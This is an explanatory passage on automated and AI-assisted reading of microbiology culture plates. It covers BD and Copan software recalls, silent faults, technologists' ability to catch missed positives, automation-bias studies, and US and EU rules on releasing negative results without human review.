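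The reviews published in 2026 broadly agree on where the evidence is strong. Li and colleagues find stronger evidence for sorting whole plates than for counting colonies, and they advise laboratories to treat an identification based on colour as provisional until another test confirms it. Wang and colleagues cite a Geneva study in which reading chromogenic plates at 18 hours found every MRSA, but they want further verification for mixed specimens. Weber and colleagues list interpreting complex cultures as a research gap because developers have trained most models on isolated colonies, pure cultures or narrow screening tasks.

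| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Find a target colour on a screening plate | Large comparisons on routine specimens, including multi-site studies |
| Tell growth from no growth in urine | Several trials, covering all three product families |
| Tell growth from no growth in other specimens | One validation at one hospital, of software not then in clinical use |
| Name species from their appearance | Mostly development studies, with the largest clinical tests on urine |
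| Decide which colony matters in a mixed wound or respiratory culture | A research gap, without an established clinical test |

A laboratory that wanted to use growth detection on tissue could fill part of this gap itself, but slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of plates with growth, the laboratory would need to test about 300 such plates with no misses. The plates that matter most are those with only one or two colonies, and a few hundred routine specimens may include very few of them.

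## What faults have led to recalls of these systems?

Since 2019, Becton Dickinson (BD) and Copan have recalled parts of their automation lines at least eight times, and all eight recalls concerned software. At least four involved faults that could occur while the technologist's screen looked normal.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which keeps a database of device recalls, defines a recall in *Recall of WASP (Walk Away Specimen Process) Instrument software* as "a correction or removal action" by a manufacturer. In this field, the manufacturer usually writes to its customers with interim instructions and updates the software, and the machine rarely goes back to the factory.

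The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how much harm the fault could do. According to RecallCheck, a website that republishes recall data, Class I means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote possibility of serious harm. Class III means harm is unlikely. All eight recalls since 2019 are Class II. The class describes potential harm, so a Class II recall is not evidence that any patient was harmed.

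The table covers the seven recalls whose faults are clear enough to sort.

| Recall | Fault | Units | Would the screen reveal it? | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, InoqulA | Plate linked to the wrong specimen | 13 | No (silent) | Specimen identity |
| March 2022, Synapsys | Update replaced laboratories' own antibiotic codes | Sites in 7 states and 5 other countries | Probably not (silent) | Settings, after each update |
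| March 2023, InoqulA+ | Plate information missing from Synapsys | 7 | Yes, as a gap (visible) | List of specimens received |
| July 2024, BD urine application | Colony count may not match the plate | 23 | Not reliably (silent) | Physical plate |
| May 2025, PhenoMATRIX | No US authorisation, with misreading as a potential risk | 14 | Often, if someone looks at the image (otherwise silent) | Image, and the plate if in doubt |
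| February 2026, ReadA | Incubator modules unreachable after a reboot | 72 or 82 | Yes (visible) | None beyond finding the plate |
| June 2026, WASPLab WebApp | Technologist's correction may not reach the record | 1 in the US | Probably not (silent) | Result in the patient's record |

### Faults that staff can see

The 2023 fault affected versions 5.1 and 5.1.1 of the InoqulA+ software. After the machine processed specimens, information about the plates did not appear in Synapsys, the program in which technologists view the images. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Kiestra InoqulA* (2023) attributes the fault to software design and lists delayed diagnosis, delayed treatment and the need for another specimen as possible consequences. BD installed a temporary fix remotely and told customers which part of the system to use to avoid the problem.

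This fault keeps a plate from appearing on the screen, so its result is missing rather than wrong. In a laboratory that plates 280 specimens a day, staff could easily overlook a few missing cultures unless they compared the specimens received with the results due. Without that check, the first person to notice might be a doctor asking where the result was.

The ReadA fault of 2026 was more obvious. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Kiestra* (2026), one or more modules could become unreachable through the remote interface after a reboot, so plates stayed in the incubator until the connection returned. The problem was intermittent and did not affect test results or specimens. BD gave customers no workaround and asked them only to read the letter, share it and return a form. The number of machines is uncertain because the FDA gives a total of 82, but its breakdown (7 in the United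 States and 65 elsewhere) adds up to 72.

BD telephoned customers on 6 February and, according to the FDA, sent follow-up letters on about 10 March. In France, BD had already written on 17 February, describing the fault as an important connectivity problem that affected every serial number (BD, 2026).

The oldest recall in this group concerned the WASP's rotating broth table, described earlier, and protected staff rather than patients. The FDA put it in Class III, and RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2131-2013* gives the number of machines as 63.

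None of these recalls was for dropped tubes or jammed plates, although those must happen far more often than the faults listed. A technologist clears the jam or an engineer repairs the gripper, so the manufacturer has no reason to write to every customer. Recalls are therefore a poor guide to how often machines break down, but they are more useful for finding faults that built-in alarms and routine checks did not stop.

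### Faults behind a normal screen

The InoqulA fault of 2019 is the clearest example of a silent error. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Kiestra InoqulA Software Version 20.3* (2019) describes an anomaly that could mismatch a specimen and a plate. This recall covers four machines, and RegDataLab's *Z-2439-2019 Class II Terminated*, a copy of a companion record, covers nine more of a related model. The affected laboratories were in six American states, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan.

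Suppose the software swaps the plates of two patients, only the first of whom has a urinary infection. The technologist reads the heavy growth on the first patient's plate correctly but reports it under the second patient's name. The second patient may get unnecessary antibiotics, while the first patient's doctor receives a negative result. Enlarging the image or checking the physical plate will not reveal the swap, because both show real growth from a real specimen. A technologist might suspect an error if, for instance, the urine had many white cells but nothing grew. To confirm the swap, someone would have to trace the plate back to its tube, or plate the specimen again if the laboratory still had it.

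*Urgent* (2019), BD's letter to French customers, linked the fault to the Reset function in the system menu and warned of delayed or incorrect results. BD told customers not to use Reset until further notice and showed them another way to restart the software. People tend to reset a machine when it has stopped. If that is how the mismatches arose, someone trying to fix a visible fault could have caused one that went unnoticed. The ReadA fault also followed a restart, so the first specimens after a restart may deserve extra checks.

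BD upgraded the software for all six affected American customers, and the FDA closed the record on 6 December 2019, a little over four months after the letter.

Two later recalls of Synapsys affected how it handled antibiotic results. When BD moved Kiestra customers to version 4.10 in 2022, the update replaced laboratories' own antibiotic codes with BD's defaults, according to *FDA recall Z-1018-2022*. These codes tell the laboratory's computers which drug a result belongs to. If a default code meant something different in a particular laboratory, a result could be recorded against the wrong drug or fail to transfer at all. Neither the plate nor its photograph shows the change, so the laboratory would have to compare its settings from before and after the update to find it.

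The other recall, listed in ItsRecalled's *Becton Dickinson & Co. recalls BD Synapsys Informatics Solution*, dates from September 2024 and covers five versions of the program. It concerned an error for laboratories using the in-line breakpoint feature. Breakpoints are the cut-offs used to classify a measurement as "susceptible" or "resistant".

### When the photograph is not enough

In July 2024 BD told American users of its Kiestra urine culture application that the automated colony count might not reflect the number of colonies on the plate. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Kiestra Urine Culture Application* (2024) warns that inaccurate counts could affect diagnosis and later care. The recall covers 23 units in 17 states. The FDA still lists it as open and the cause as under investigation.

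Whether a technologist at the screen could spot a wrong count depends on its cause. If the photograph shows 60 colonies and the software counts 20, the technologist will probably notice. If some colonies do not show up in the photograph, the technologist's count from the image will be wrong too. BD seems to have taken the second possibility seriously, because its instructions required users to compare the images with the actual agar plate.

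While that instruction applies, technologists have to fetch the plate to verify a count, which removes much of the benefit of reading from a screen. The Edmonton evaluation of the same application cannot show whether the photographs are complete, because its technologists also read from the photographs.

The FDA refers only to a "potential risk" and does not say that BD or a customer had found a wrong count. The recall is a reason to compare a sample of images with their plates, but it does not provide an error rate.

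### A correction that did not reach the record

The most recent recall is the most troubling for human supervision, because the fault took effect after the technologist had reviewed the plate correctly. PhenoMATRIX suggests a result for each plate, and the technologist can accept it or choose another in WebApp, the program staff use to operate the WASPLab. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall WASPLab* (2026), a bug could stop the technologist's choice from replacing the suggestion. The WASPLab might then send the software's result to the laboratory information system, and it could then reach the patient's report.

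Copan WASP's *Avis de sécurité urgent* (2026), the letter to French customers, lists the conditions that must all hold at once for the fault to occur. The laboratory must be running WebApp 2.33.1, 2.33.3 or 2.34.2, with PhenoMATRIX installed and more than one PhenoMATRIX protocol set up. The technologist must change a suggested result in the last folder of plates after dealing with all the earlier folders and sending their results. That last folder must fit on the screen without the "Load more" button, and the system must be running slowly at that moment.

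The last condition helps explain how such a bug could remain in three versions of the program. A tester who followed the same steps on a day without delays would see the correction go through. A laboratory that tested the software before using it on patients could easily have missed the fault for the same reason.

The fault is probably rare, but the only results it can affect are those a technologist has changed after judging the software to be wrong. Copan writes that the bug has no effect on the performance of PhenoMATRIX. That is true of how the software reads the plates, but the laboratory's final results also depend on the technologists' corrections.

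The harm from this bug depends on what is in the last folder. Many laboratories would presumably read the likely positives first and the negatives last. A correction in the negative folder would then be a missed positive that someone had caught, and the bug could turn it back into a miss. A folder that needs the "Load more" button is safe from the bug, and the negative folder is usually large, so the danger would be greatest in a small batch. If the technologist sent the colony for identification anyway, somebody would probably notice that the later findings contradicted the negative result. A correction from "growth" to "insignificant growth" might have no follow-up that would reveal the error.

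The only reliable way to catch the error is to open the patient's record and see which result arrived. Looking again at the image or the physical plate would not help, since the technologist has already read the plate correctly. Copan released a corrected version on 15 June 2026. It told customers to arrange the update with their distributor and, until then, to check the transmitted result whenever they had changed a suggestion.

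If PhenoMATRIX made errors at the same rate as in the earlier example of 1,000 urine cultures, and technologists corrected them all, they would have about 112 results to look up.

The FDA lists one affected unit in the United States, in Arizona. Health Canada lists two instruments by serial number, without naming the laboratories, and classifies the recall as Type II under its own system (*WASPLab*). The French medicines regulator, ANSM, published the company's letter on 25 June (*Bactériologie*, 2026). Copan WASP (2023) had previously reported an anomaly in WebApp version 2.25 in a safety notice to French customers.

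### PhenoMATRIX and its missing authorisation

The PhenoMATRIX software was recalled in May 2025 on the stated ground that it lacked premarket authorisation in the United States. RegDataLab's *Z-1812-2025 Class II Ongoing*, a copy of the FDA record, adds that there was therefore a potential risk of inaccurate colony counts or descriptions, which could affect diagnosis and care. The record infers this risk from the lack of authorisation and does not cite a misread plate.

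The wording about counts closely resembles that of BD's recall ten months earlier, which is another reason not to read it as describing particular errors at Copan's customers. Copan's recall covered all versions of the software, with 14 units in 13 states. Two of the units were in California, according to *Copan Wasp PhenoMATRIX* (2025), a notice from the California Department of Public Health.

Copan's American brochure *PhenoMATRIX® Advanced Artificial Intelligence for Microbiology* (2025), dated the same month as the recall, promotes automatic reading and interpretation of cultures and discloses in a footnote that the software "is not FDA cleared".

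Copan began the recall on 6 May 2025. The FDA received Copan's application for clearance ten days later and cleared PhenoMATRIX on 22 January 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Copan does not appear to have commented publicly on the recall. Its announcement of the clearance, *PhenoMATRIX® Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance* (2026), calls the decision "a significant milestone" and does not mention the recall.

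The application included the kind of evidence that had been found lacking at the time of the recall. Innolitics summarises a study of 5,845 images at three American laboratories. The software detected growth on essentially all the plates where experienced readers saw it (95% confidence interval 99.8% to 100%). Its accuracy in estimating the amount of growth ranged from 90.1% to 99.3%, so at the low end about one estimate in ten was wrong. The manufacturer's data suggest that the software was unlikely to miss growth altogether, and that the concern about inaccurate counts was reasonable.

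The brochure advertised detection of MRSA and VRE on chromogenic screening agars, which the clearance does not name. The clearance names blood-based agar, chocolate agar, MacConkey agar and one chromogenic agar, CHROMagar Orientation. According to the clearance documents that Innolitics republishes, trained staff must evaluate every image, so a technologist would have a chance to notice a misreading.

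RegDataLab and RecallCheck's *PhenoMATRIX* both list the recall as ongoing. Copan's customers may already have an authorised product, though, because the FDA can leave a record open long after the main problem is resolved. RecallCheck also tells readers to stop using the device and consult their healthcare provider, but this looks like standard text for any medical product rather than an instruction to laboratories.

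The recall concerned only authorisation in the United States. Other countries have their own rules, so the recall did not affect whether hospitals in Vancouver, Toronto or Geneva were allowed to use PhenoMATRIX.

### Harm to patients

None of the recall records mentions an injured patient, but injuries would normally appear in adverse-event reports, which the FDA collects separately. So the recall records don't show whether any of these faults harmed someone.

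Even a complete set of adverse-event reports could miss harm caused by these systems. American hospitals must by law report deaths and serious injuries related to a device, as RecallCheck notes, and both BD and Copan ask customers to report any harm. But a hospital can report only harm it has connected with the device. If a patient with a urinary infection gets worse after a negative culture, the doctor may suspect a poor specimen, earlier antibiotics or a different illness, all much more obvious explanations than a mismatch inside a plating robot. The same fault could also harm a patient in another ward who was treated on the basis of the first patient's bacteria, and nobody would have a reason to connect the two cases.

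Visible faults are more likely to be reported, and they tend to do less damage. For example, when a plate is stuck in an incubator, staff know which patient is waiting and why, and they can telephone the ward.

The machine's own records may be the best source of information on silent errors. After the 2019 recall, BD began examining the log files of every customer with the faulty InoqulA software to see whether any specimens and plates had been mismatched, and it promised to tell each customer the result. This search could have produced a count of silent errors, but it was still listed as in progress when the FDA closed the record that December.

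## How well do people catch the machines' errors?

Technologists should catch most of the software's false alarms, because every flagged plate goes to a person who can test the colony. Nobody knows how many of its missed positives they catch, and no published experiment seems to have planted known errors in a plate reader's output and asked technologists to find them. The closest evidence comes from studies of how often technologists disagree with each other and from experiments on radiologists who use similar software.

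### How often people disagree about a plate

The largest count of disagreement among human readers comes from trials of APAS, described in a 2016 letter by Glasson and colleagues. Panels of three microbiologists read 10,077 urine cultures at one American and two Australian laboratories. All the readers had demonstrated their competence and followed the same written rules. Glasson and colleagues compared each reading with the panel's majority.

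Readers put the amount of growth in a different band from the majority's in 5.5% of readings on blood agar and 1.5% on MacConkey agar, which suppresses many of the skin and genital bacteria that clutter a blood plate. Gammel and colleagues quote these figures as the range of human disagreement over colony counts. The bands were ten times apart, but one colony more or less could move a plate near a boundary into another band. Readers disagreed more about the colonies' appearance, departing from the majority on 12.5% of the colony types on blood agar.

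For the patient, the important decision is whether the culture needs more work. On that decision, 1,100 of 30,231 readings (3.6%) differed from the majority. When three readers choose between two answers, any split is two to one, so each of those readings came from a different urine culture, and the panels split on about 11% of all cultures.

In 591 of the 1,100 cases, the dissenting microbiologist had called the culture negative. The letter does not give the number of positive cultures. If 71% were positive, as in the 2017 APAS trial, a single microbiologist missed about 2.7% of positives and wrongly flagged about 5.9% of negatives. APAS missed fewer positives in that trial (1.0%) but wrongly flagged more negatives (15.5%). The comparison slightly favours the microbiologists, because each one's own vote counted towards the majority. Glasson's employer developed APAS and stood to gain from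 evidence that people make errors, but the letter also includes a warning against relying too much on a panel's consensus when testing new technology.

The 2020 evaluation of APAS Independence in Melbourne found more disagreement, with microbiologists' counts matching the consensus 88.6% of the time. That figure combines the two plates from each specimen, so a microbiologist who differed from the consensus on either plate was probably recorded as disagreeing.

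### Reading from a screen

Technologists on an automated line mostly read photographs of plates, and may see different things in them than they would on the plates themselves. In the 2017 trial, Glasson and colleagues gave photographs of 500 urine cultures to a second panel of three microbiologists and compared its majority readings with those of the people who had examined the actual plates. The two sets of readings agreed on the amount of growth for 92.1% of the 1,000 plates. When they differed, the count from the photographs was higher about two-thirds of the time, probably because the images were large and well lit.

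The panels agreed less well on which cultures needed more work. The screen panel dismissed 9.2% of the cultures that the bench panel had called positive. That is over three times the estimated miss rate for a single microbiologist at the bench, even though a majority decision should vary less than one person's. The screen may not be the only cause, because the two panels had different members and all the screen readers worked at the company that developed APAS.

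The screen panel recognised 99.4% of colonies resembling *E. coli* on blood agar, but only 88.8% of various small colonies and 81.5% of those resembling staphylococci. The software also misses small colonies most often, so a technologist who checks its work on a screen may have trouble with the same plates.

When a screen reading differs from a microscope reading, the screen reading is not necessarily the worse one. *Performances of automated digital imaging of Gram-stained slides with on-screen reading* reports a comparison of the two methods on 443 slides of stained bacteria. The readings differed on 22.8% of the slides, and on 42% of those from respiratory specimens. When checked against what grew in culture, however, both methods had a sensitivity of 84.1%.

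### Errors that surface after the report

A laboratory that discovers a mistake after sending out a result issues a corrected report. *Clinical Impact Associated with Corrected Results in Clinical Microbiology Testing* (Yuan, Astion and colleagues, 2005) followed up 480 consecutive corrected microbiology reports issued over nine months, more than 50 a month. A physician first reviewed each report, and the team then used medical records and interviews with the treating doctors to work out whether the error had affected the patient. The study predates today's plate-sorting software, but it shows that laboratories regularly found mistakes after the doctor could have acted on them.

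*Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, a review of laboratory medicine in general, cites an analysis in which 0.01% of reported results needed correction. Staff had documented telling the responsible person about the change in 58% of those cases.

Such a low rate is weak evidence of accuracy because a laboratory corrects only the errors it notices. Even if a patient with a missed infection sends another specimen and it grows *E. coli*, the laboratory will report a new positive result and probably never correct the old one.

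### Which plates reach a person

The errors that people can catch depend on which plates they see and whether they already know the software's answer.

| Form of supervision | What the person sees | Errors the person can catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reading | Every plate, with the software's answer hidden | Missed positives and false alarms | Growth that both overlook |
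| Review of flagged plates | Only plates the software flagged | False alarms, wrong counts and wrong names | Every missed positive |
| Batch review of negatives | Many software-negative plates at a time | Obvious growth, or a run of similar errors | Single or faint colonies |

A technologist who reviews only flagged plates can be very careful and still catch none of the positives the software missed. Independent reading catches the most, but it saves no labour and some software makes it difficult. Van der Walt and colleagues note that BD's Synapsys shows the technologist the urine application's results and has no way to hide them. To get independent readings for their study, they had to load the images into a separate program.

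The value of batch review depends partly on the size of the pictures. One of the monitors in the 2017 APAS trial was 2,560 pixels wide and 1,600 high. If it displayed 20 plates in four rows of five, each 90-millimetre plate would be at most 400 pixels across, and a colony 0.2 millimetres wide would cover about one pixel. A technologist could enlarge any plate that looked suspicious, but a colony that small would not make a plate look suspicious. Four of the five plates that the Lausanne software missed had only one or two colonies.

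The threshold also affects how many undercounted cultures are hidden in a batch. In Edmonton, raising the limit for BD's application from fewer than ten colonies to fewer than 100 would have increased the cultures eligible for batch review from 382 to 622, half the total. Technologists had seen at least 100 colonies on 12 of the 622.

All these forms of supervision start from the image, so none of them would reveal a swapped plate or a correction that never reached the patient's record.

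### Deferring to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists correctly rated 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82.3% and 45.5%.

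An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews is more relevant to missed positives. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without software that marked suspicious areas. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the software failed to mark was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. In batch review, staff get the same reassurance about every plate on the screen.

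Experience may give some protection against the machine's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as clearly normal in 63% of readings without a false mark from the software, but in only 23% when the software wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without the false mark.

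It is less clear whether training helps. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received erroneous suggestions still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course had reduced the effect.

These tests are mostly artificial, but clinicians' deference to machines has also affected treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of all cases led to unnecessary drugs.

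Software flags probably sway technologists reading plates less than they sway radiologists reading mammograms, because a technologist can pick a suspicious colony and find out what it is, whereas a mammogram rating is a judgement. Being able to test colonies helps much less when the software calls a plate negative, because a technologist who sees no colony has nothing to test.

Errors were also much more frequent in the Dratsch experiment, where three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 urine cultures, 3 of the roughly 595 software-negative plates are missed positives, or about one in 200. A technologist who approves 200 negatives a day would have about one missed positive to find each day, usually a plate with only a few colonies. If one positive in 1,000 is a serious miss, as assumed earlier, there would be one in every 2,000 or so negatives, and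 this technologist would see one about every two working weeks.

People find it hard to stay attentive when errors are rare, and each uneventful batch gives them more reason to trust the software. Sánchez notes that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, all familiar in a hospital laboratory. Errors were common in the mammography experiments, so the results may understate how often people overlook rare ones.

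Requiring a person to approve each batch does not solve this problem. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, warns that automation bias can turn a clinician into "a procedural confirmer of machine output". It argues that people can supervise a system only if they have the knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it.

### The arithmetic of a second look

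Suppose software misses 1% of positive cultures, and a technologist then looks at every plate it called negative. The share of positives that escape both is

software's miss rate × technologist's miss rate on the plates the software missed

If the software misses 1% of positive plates and the technologist overlooks 5% of those, together they miss 0.05% of positives, or one in 2,000. This estimate is fair if the technologist misses 5% of positives generally and the two make mistakes for unrelated reasons. But if both have trouble with the same faint colonies, the technologist might overlook half the plates that the software missed. Then together they miss 0.5% of positives, or one in 200, which is ten times the first estimate.

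The table applies these rates to the 1,000-culture example, with its 300 positives, and to a laboratory the size of Dynacare, with about 188,500 positives a year.

| Technologist's miss rate on plates the software missed | Positives that escape | Escapes per 1,000 cultures | Escapes per year in the large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 1% | 3 | 1,885 |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.15 | 94 |
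| 50% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 943 |

A director could not use a proficiency test on ordinary plates to determine which row applies. The test measures how often technologists miss positives in general, and most of those are easy to see. The calculation depends on how often they miss the few positives that the software missed.

The most useful figures come from breast screening. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women. They could see the marks of a first reader, either commercial software or another radiologist. The second reader overlooked or dismissed the cancer in 13 (4%) of the 316 readings where the first reader had found it, and missed it in 32 (62%) of the 52 readings where the first reader had also missed it.

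If the second readers' mistakes had been unrelated to the first readers', they would have missed about 12% in both groups. Some of the gap must be due to cancers that are hard for anyone to see, and some may be due to the lack of a mark. The odds that second readers would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software, though mainly for false alarms, so simple deference to the machine does not fully explain the gap.

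The 62% is only a rough guide. It includes cancers missed by radiologists as well as by software, and the 52 readings involved at most 23 different cancers, since several readers saw the same cases. The study also included far more cancers than normal screening does, and at least one author worked for the company that makes the software.

There are hints that people and software make the same errors in microbiology too. The later review in Edmonton suggested that technologists had also underestimated the growth on at least six of the nine plates where the BD application did, all of them covered in very fine colonies. Software may learn such errors from people. Dien Bard, Prinzi and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2024*, report that people often interpret cultures inconsistently and that software trained on poorly chosen examples can perpetuate human errors.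 They recommend training it on the consensus of several expert readers.

The *S. aureus* plates at Johns Hopkins seem to suggest the opposite, because the software and the technologists missed different positives. But the study rechecked only the plates on which the two disagreed, so it could not detect a positive that both missed.

A laboratory could measure the overlap by mixing images of positives that the software is known to have missed into its batches of negatives. If technologists overlooked about half of 100 such images, their true miss rate would almost certainly lie between 40% and 60%, which is easily distinguished from 5%. Using obvious positives instead would overstate the reviewers' ability to catch the software's errors. Reviewers might also perform better during the test because they would have more positives to find.

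### Growth that people overlook

More human reading does not necessarily mean fewer errors. In Edmonton, van der Walt and colleagues attributed 59 disagreements over whether a plate had at least 100 colonies to technologists missing growth. The colonies were tiny or faint in 22 cases but readily visible in the other 37. Each reading was the joint result of two or three technologists, so at least two people had probably made the same mistake in most of these cases.

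The 37 visible cases look like lapses of attention, which software does not have. Alanna Woodward, a microbiology manager in Lubbock, Texas, makes this argument in the trade magazine article *Artificial intelligence pushes lab automation forward* (MLO, 2021). She says the software can detect colonies that staff miss, "especially when the MLS [medical laboratory scientist] is tired or distracted." Her laboratory had been a test site for the product, so she may not be neutral. But the Johns Hopkins results support her claim, because the software there flagged five MRSA plates that technologists had overlooked.

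Extra human reading can also add errors. If a technologist reviewed the 592 correctly cleared plates in the 1,000-culture example and wrongly flagged 5.9% of them, the rate estimated from the APAS panels, about 35 would get unnecessary work. The extra reading would find at most three missed positives. The number of plates wrongly flagged would probably be lower than 35, because the software also found nothing on them.

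Second readers can overturn a correct result. In the breast-screening study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but rejected 13 that the first reader had found, so sensitivity rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%. They were much better at removing false alarms, which raised specificity from 71.7% to 81.6%. If technologists behave the same way, supervision will do more to prevent unnecessary work than to catch missed infections.

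The strongest evidence that software can improve results while people read less comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. According to Sánchez, the trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. With AI, radiologists' screen-reading workload was 44% lower, and the programme detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that readers missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). No comparable trial in microbiology seems to have followed patients to see whether software-assisted reading leaves more infections undetected.

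## When can a result be released without a person looking at the plate?

In the United States, a laboratory may report a negative urine culture from APAS without anyone examining the plate, but trained staff must evaluate every image that PhenoMATRIX sorts. The FDA set these conditions when it authorised each product. Other countries have their own rules, and every laboratory must show that its arrangement is safe for its own patients.

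Technologists and software can share the review of plate images in three ways. In the first, a technologist opens every image and the software only arranges the work. The second is batch review. Aquino (2020), in the trade magazine CAP Today, reports that technologists at TriCore, a laboratory in Albuquerque, used WASPLab to view 30 probable negatives at a time and confirm them all with a single action. The third is automatic release, in which a negative result goes to the patient's record without anyone examining the plate.

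### What the FDA has authorised

FDA records support letting both the older APAS Compact and the newer APAS Independence release negative urine results without human review, though accounts differ on which model may do so. Brenton and colleagues write that the Compact could release a "No growth" result without user intervention, whereas Aquino describes the Independence clearing negative plates. An FDA order of 6 October 2016 created the legal category for the Compact. FDA's *Product Classification* requires a trained microbiologist to review all urine plates that the Compact calls positive, but not those it calls negative. According to Innolitics (2019), the FDA cleared the Independence for urine on the same terms on 15 May 2019.

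The permission is implicit, because neither intended-use statement mentions releasing results. The FDA describes it most clearly in its 2026 summary of PhenoMATRIX, republished by Innolitics, where it compares the product with APAS. Under "Result management", the FDA writes that negative plates on the Independence "are automatically managed by the device".

| Product and use | FDA decision | What a person must review |
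|---|---|---|
| APAS Compact, urine | October 2016 | Plates called positive |
| APAS Independence, urine | May 2019 | Plates called positive |
| APAS Independence, MRSA nose swabs | October 2021 | Plates called presumptive MRSA and, on one of two agars, presumptive non-MRSA |
| PhenoMATRIX, several specimens and agars | January 2026 | All images |

PhenoMATRIX was recalled in 2025 because it lacked clearance. It now has clearance, on the condition that a microbiologist reviews the images. In tests on stored images, the software put colony counts in the right band for 83.6% of CHROMagar Orientation plates, short of the 90% target, and it labelled some plates with growth as "No Growth", in under 3% of cases. The FDA accepted these results partly because a microbiologist would look at every image, including those without growth. An American laboratory that released PhenoMATRIX negatives automatically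 would remove the safeguard on which the clearance depends.

Batch review may satisfy the condition. The summary describes a microbiologist going through each folder of images to confirm or change the result, and it sets no minimum image size or viewing time. Copan's press release, carried by AAP, also says trained staff make the final decisions, but adds that the company plans further submissions to widen the product's uses.

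The position of BD's applications is less clear. LabMedica's *MRSA AI Diagnostics Software Helps Enhance Microbiology Lab Efficiency and Workflow* (2023) reports that the MRSA application can group plates for "batch review and release of negative results", with minimal human intervention. That describes the second arrangement and fits what Chiu and colleagues wrote in 2022 about BD's software. But the LabMedica article does not quote the FDA's conditions for the MRSA application or cover the urine application. A laboratory would have to check the intended-use statement for its version of each application before releasing results automatically.

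### Who answers for the result

In the United States, regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) make the laboratory director responsible for accurate reporting, even for delegated tasks. Before using an FDA-cleared system on patients, the laboratory must verify that it can match the manufacturer's stated performance. If the laboratory modifies the system, it must establish the performance itself, which takes more evidence. The manufacturer answers to the FDA for product defects, but the director remains responsible for accurate reporting when the laboratory uses cleared software.

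Many laboratories elsewhere seek accreditation under ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories. Li and colleagues point out that under the 2022 edition, the laboratory, not the vendor, remains responsible for a released count. The standard allows automated release if the laboratory defines and validates its criteria, rechecks them after relevant changes, and can suspend release quickly.

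The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022, has no general rule that a person must see each culture plate. As in the United States, the limits on releasing results without a person looking come from the product's intended purpose. The manufacturer must state that purpose and support it with performance evidence, which an outside body must assess for most products above the lowest risk class.

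The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment, so the requirement would cover many plate readers but perhaps not all. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and the laboratory must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. A laboratory could meet these requirements without having someone look at every negative plate.

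The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as diagnostics. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that the Act should no longer apply directly to diagnostics, so the duty could change again.

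### Two hospitals' experience

Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis acquired an APAS Independence in December 2018. According to Aquino, staff incubate urine plates in ordinary incubators and load them into the machine in the morning, and it removes the negatives from the workflow within 16 seconds. Glen Hansen, the laboratory's medical director, estimated this saved one to two hours of handling a day.

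As of August 2020, the machine was not yet connected to the reporting system, so Hennepin had automated the clearing of negative plates from the bench but not the release of results. Its trial covered 720 urines, of which the laboratory had reported 374 as no growth. APAS agreed on 370 of these and rejected the other four because of defects in the agar. It flagged every positive, either as significant growth or for review. At most 346 of the urines were positive, so the trial could not rule out a miss rate of nearly 1%.

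Nova Scotia's health authority has considered automatically releasing some positive results as well. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for use with Identifying Urine Culture Results* (Davidson, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a poster hosted by Copan, describes a test of PhenoMATRIX on 2,972 urines in Halifax after 16 hours of incubation. The software put 1,701 of them (57%) into three categories that the laboratory might release automatically: no growth, no significant growth and *E. coli*. Technologists read the same images, and the team investigated differences in eight of the 1,701 results.

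| Software's result | Technologist's result | Finding on review | Correct, according to the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | Pure growth | Yeast | Technologist |
| No growth | Pure growth | No growth | Software |
| No significant growth | Mixed growth | No significant growth | Software |
| *E. coli* | No significant growth | Over 100,000 CFU/mL *E. coli*, plus insignificant growth | Software |
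| *E. coli* | No significant growth | No significant growth | Technologist |
| *E. coli* | Mixed growth | Over 100,000 *E. coli*, with two colony types | Neither wrong |
| *E. coli* | Mixed growth | Over 100,000 *E. coli* and 60,000 enterococci | Neither wrong |
| *E. coli* | Pure growth | *E. coli* | Neither wrong |

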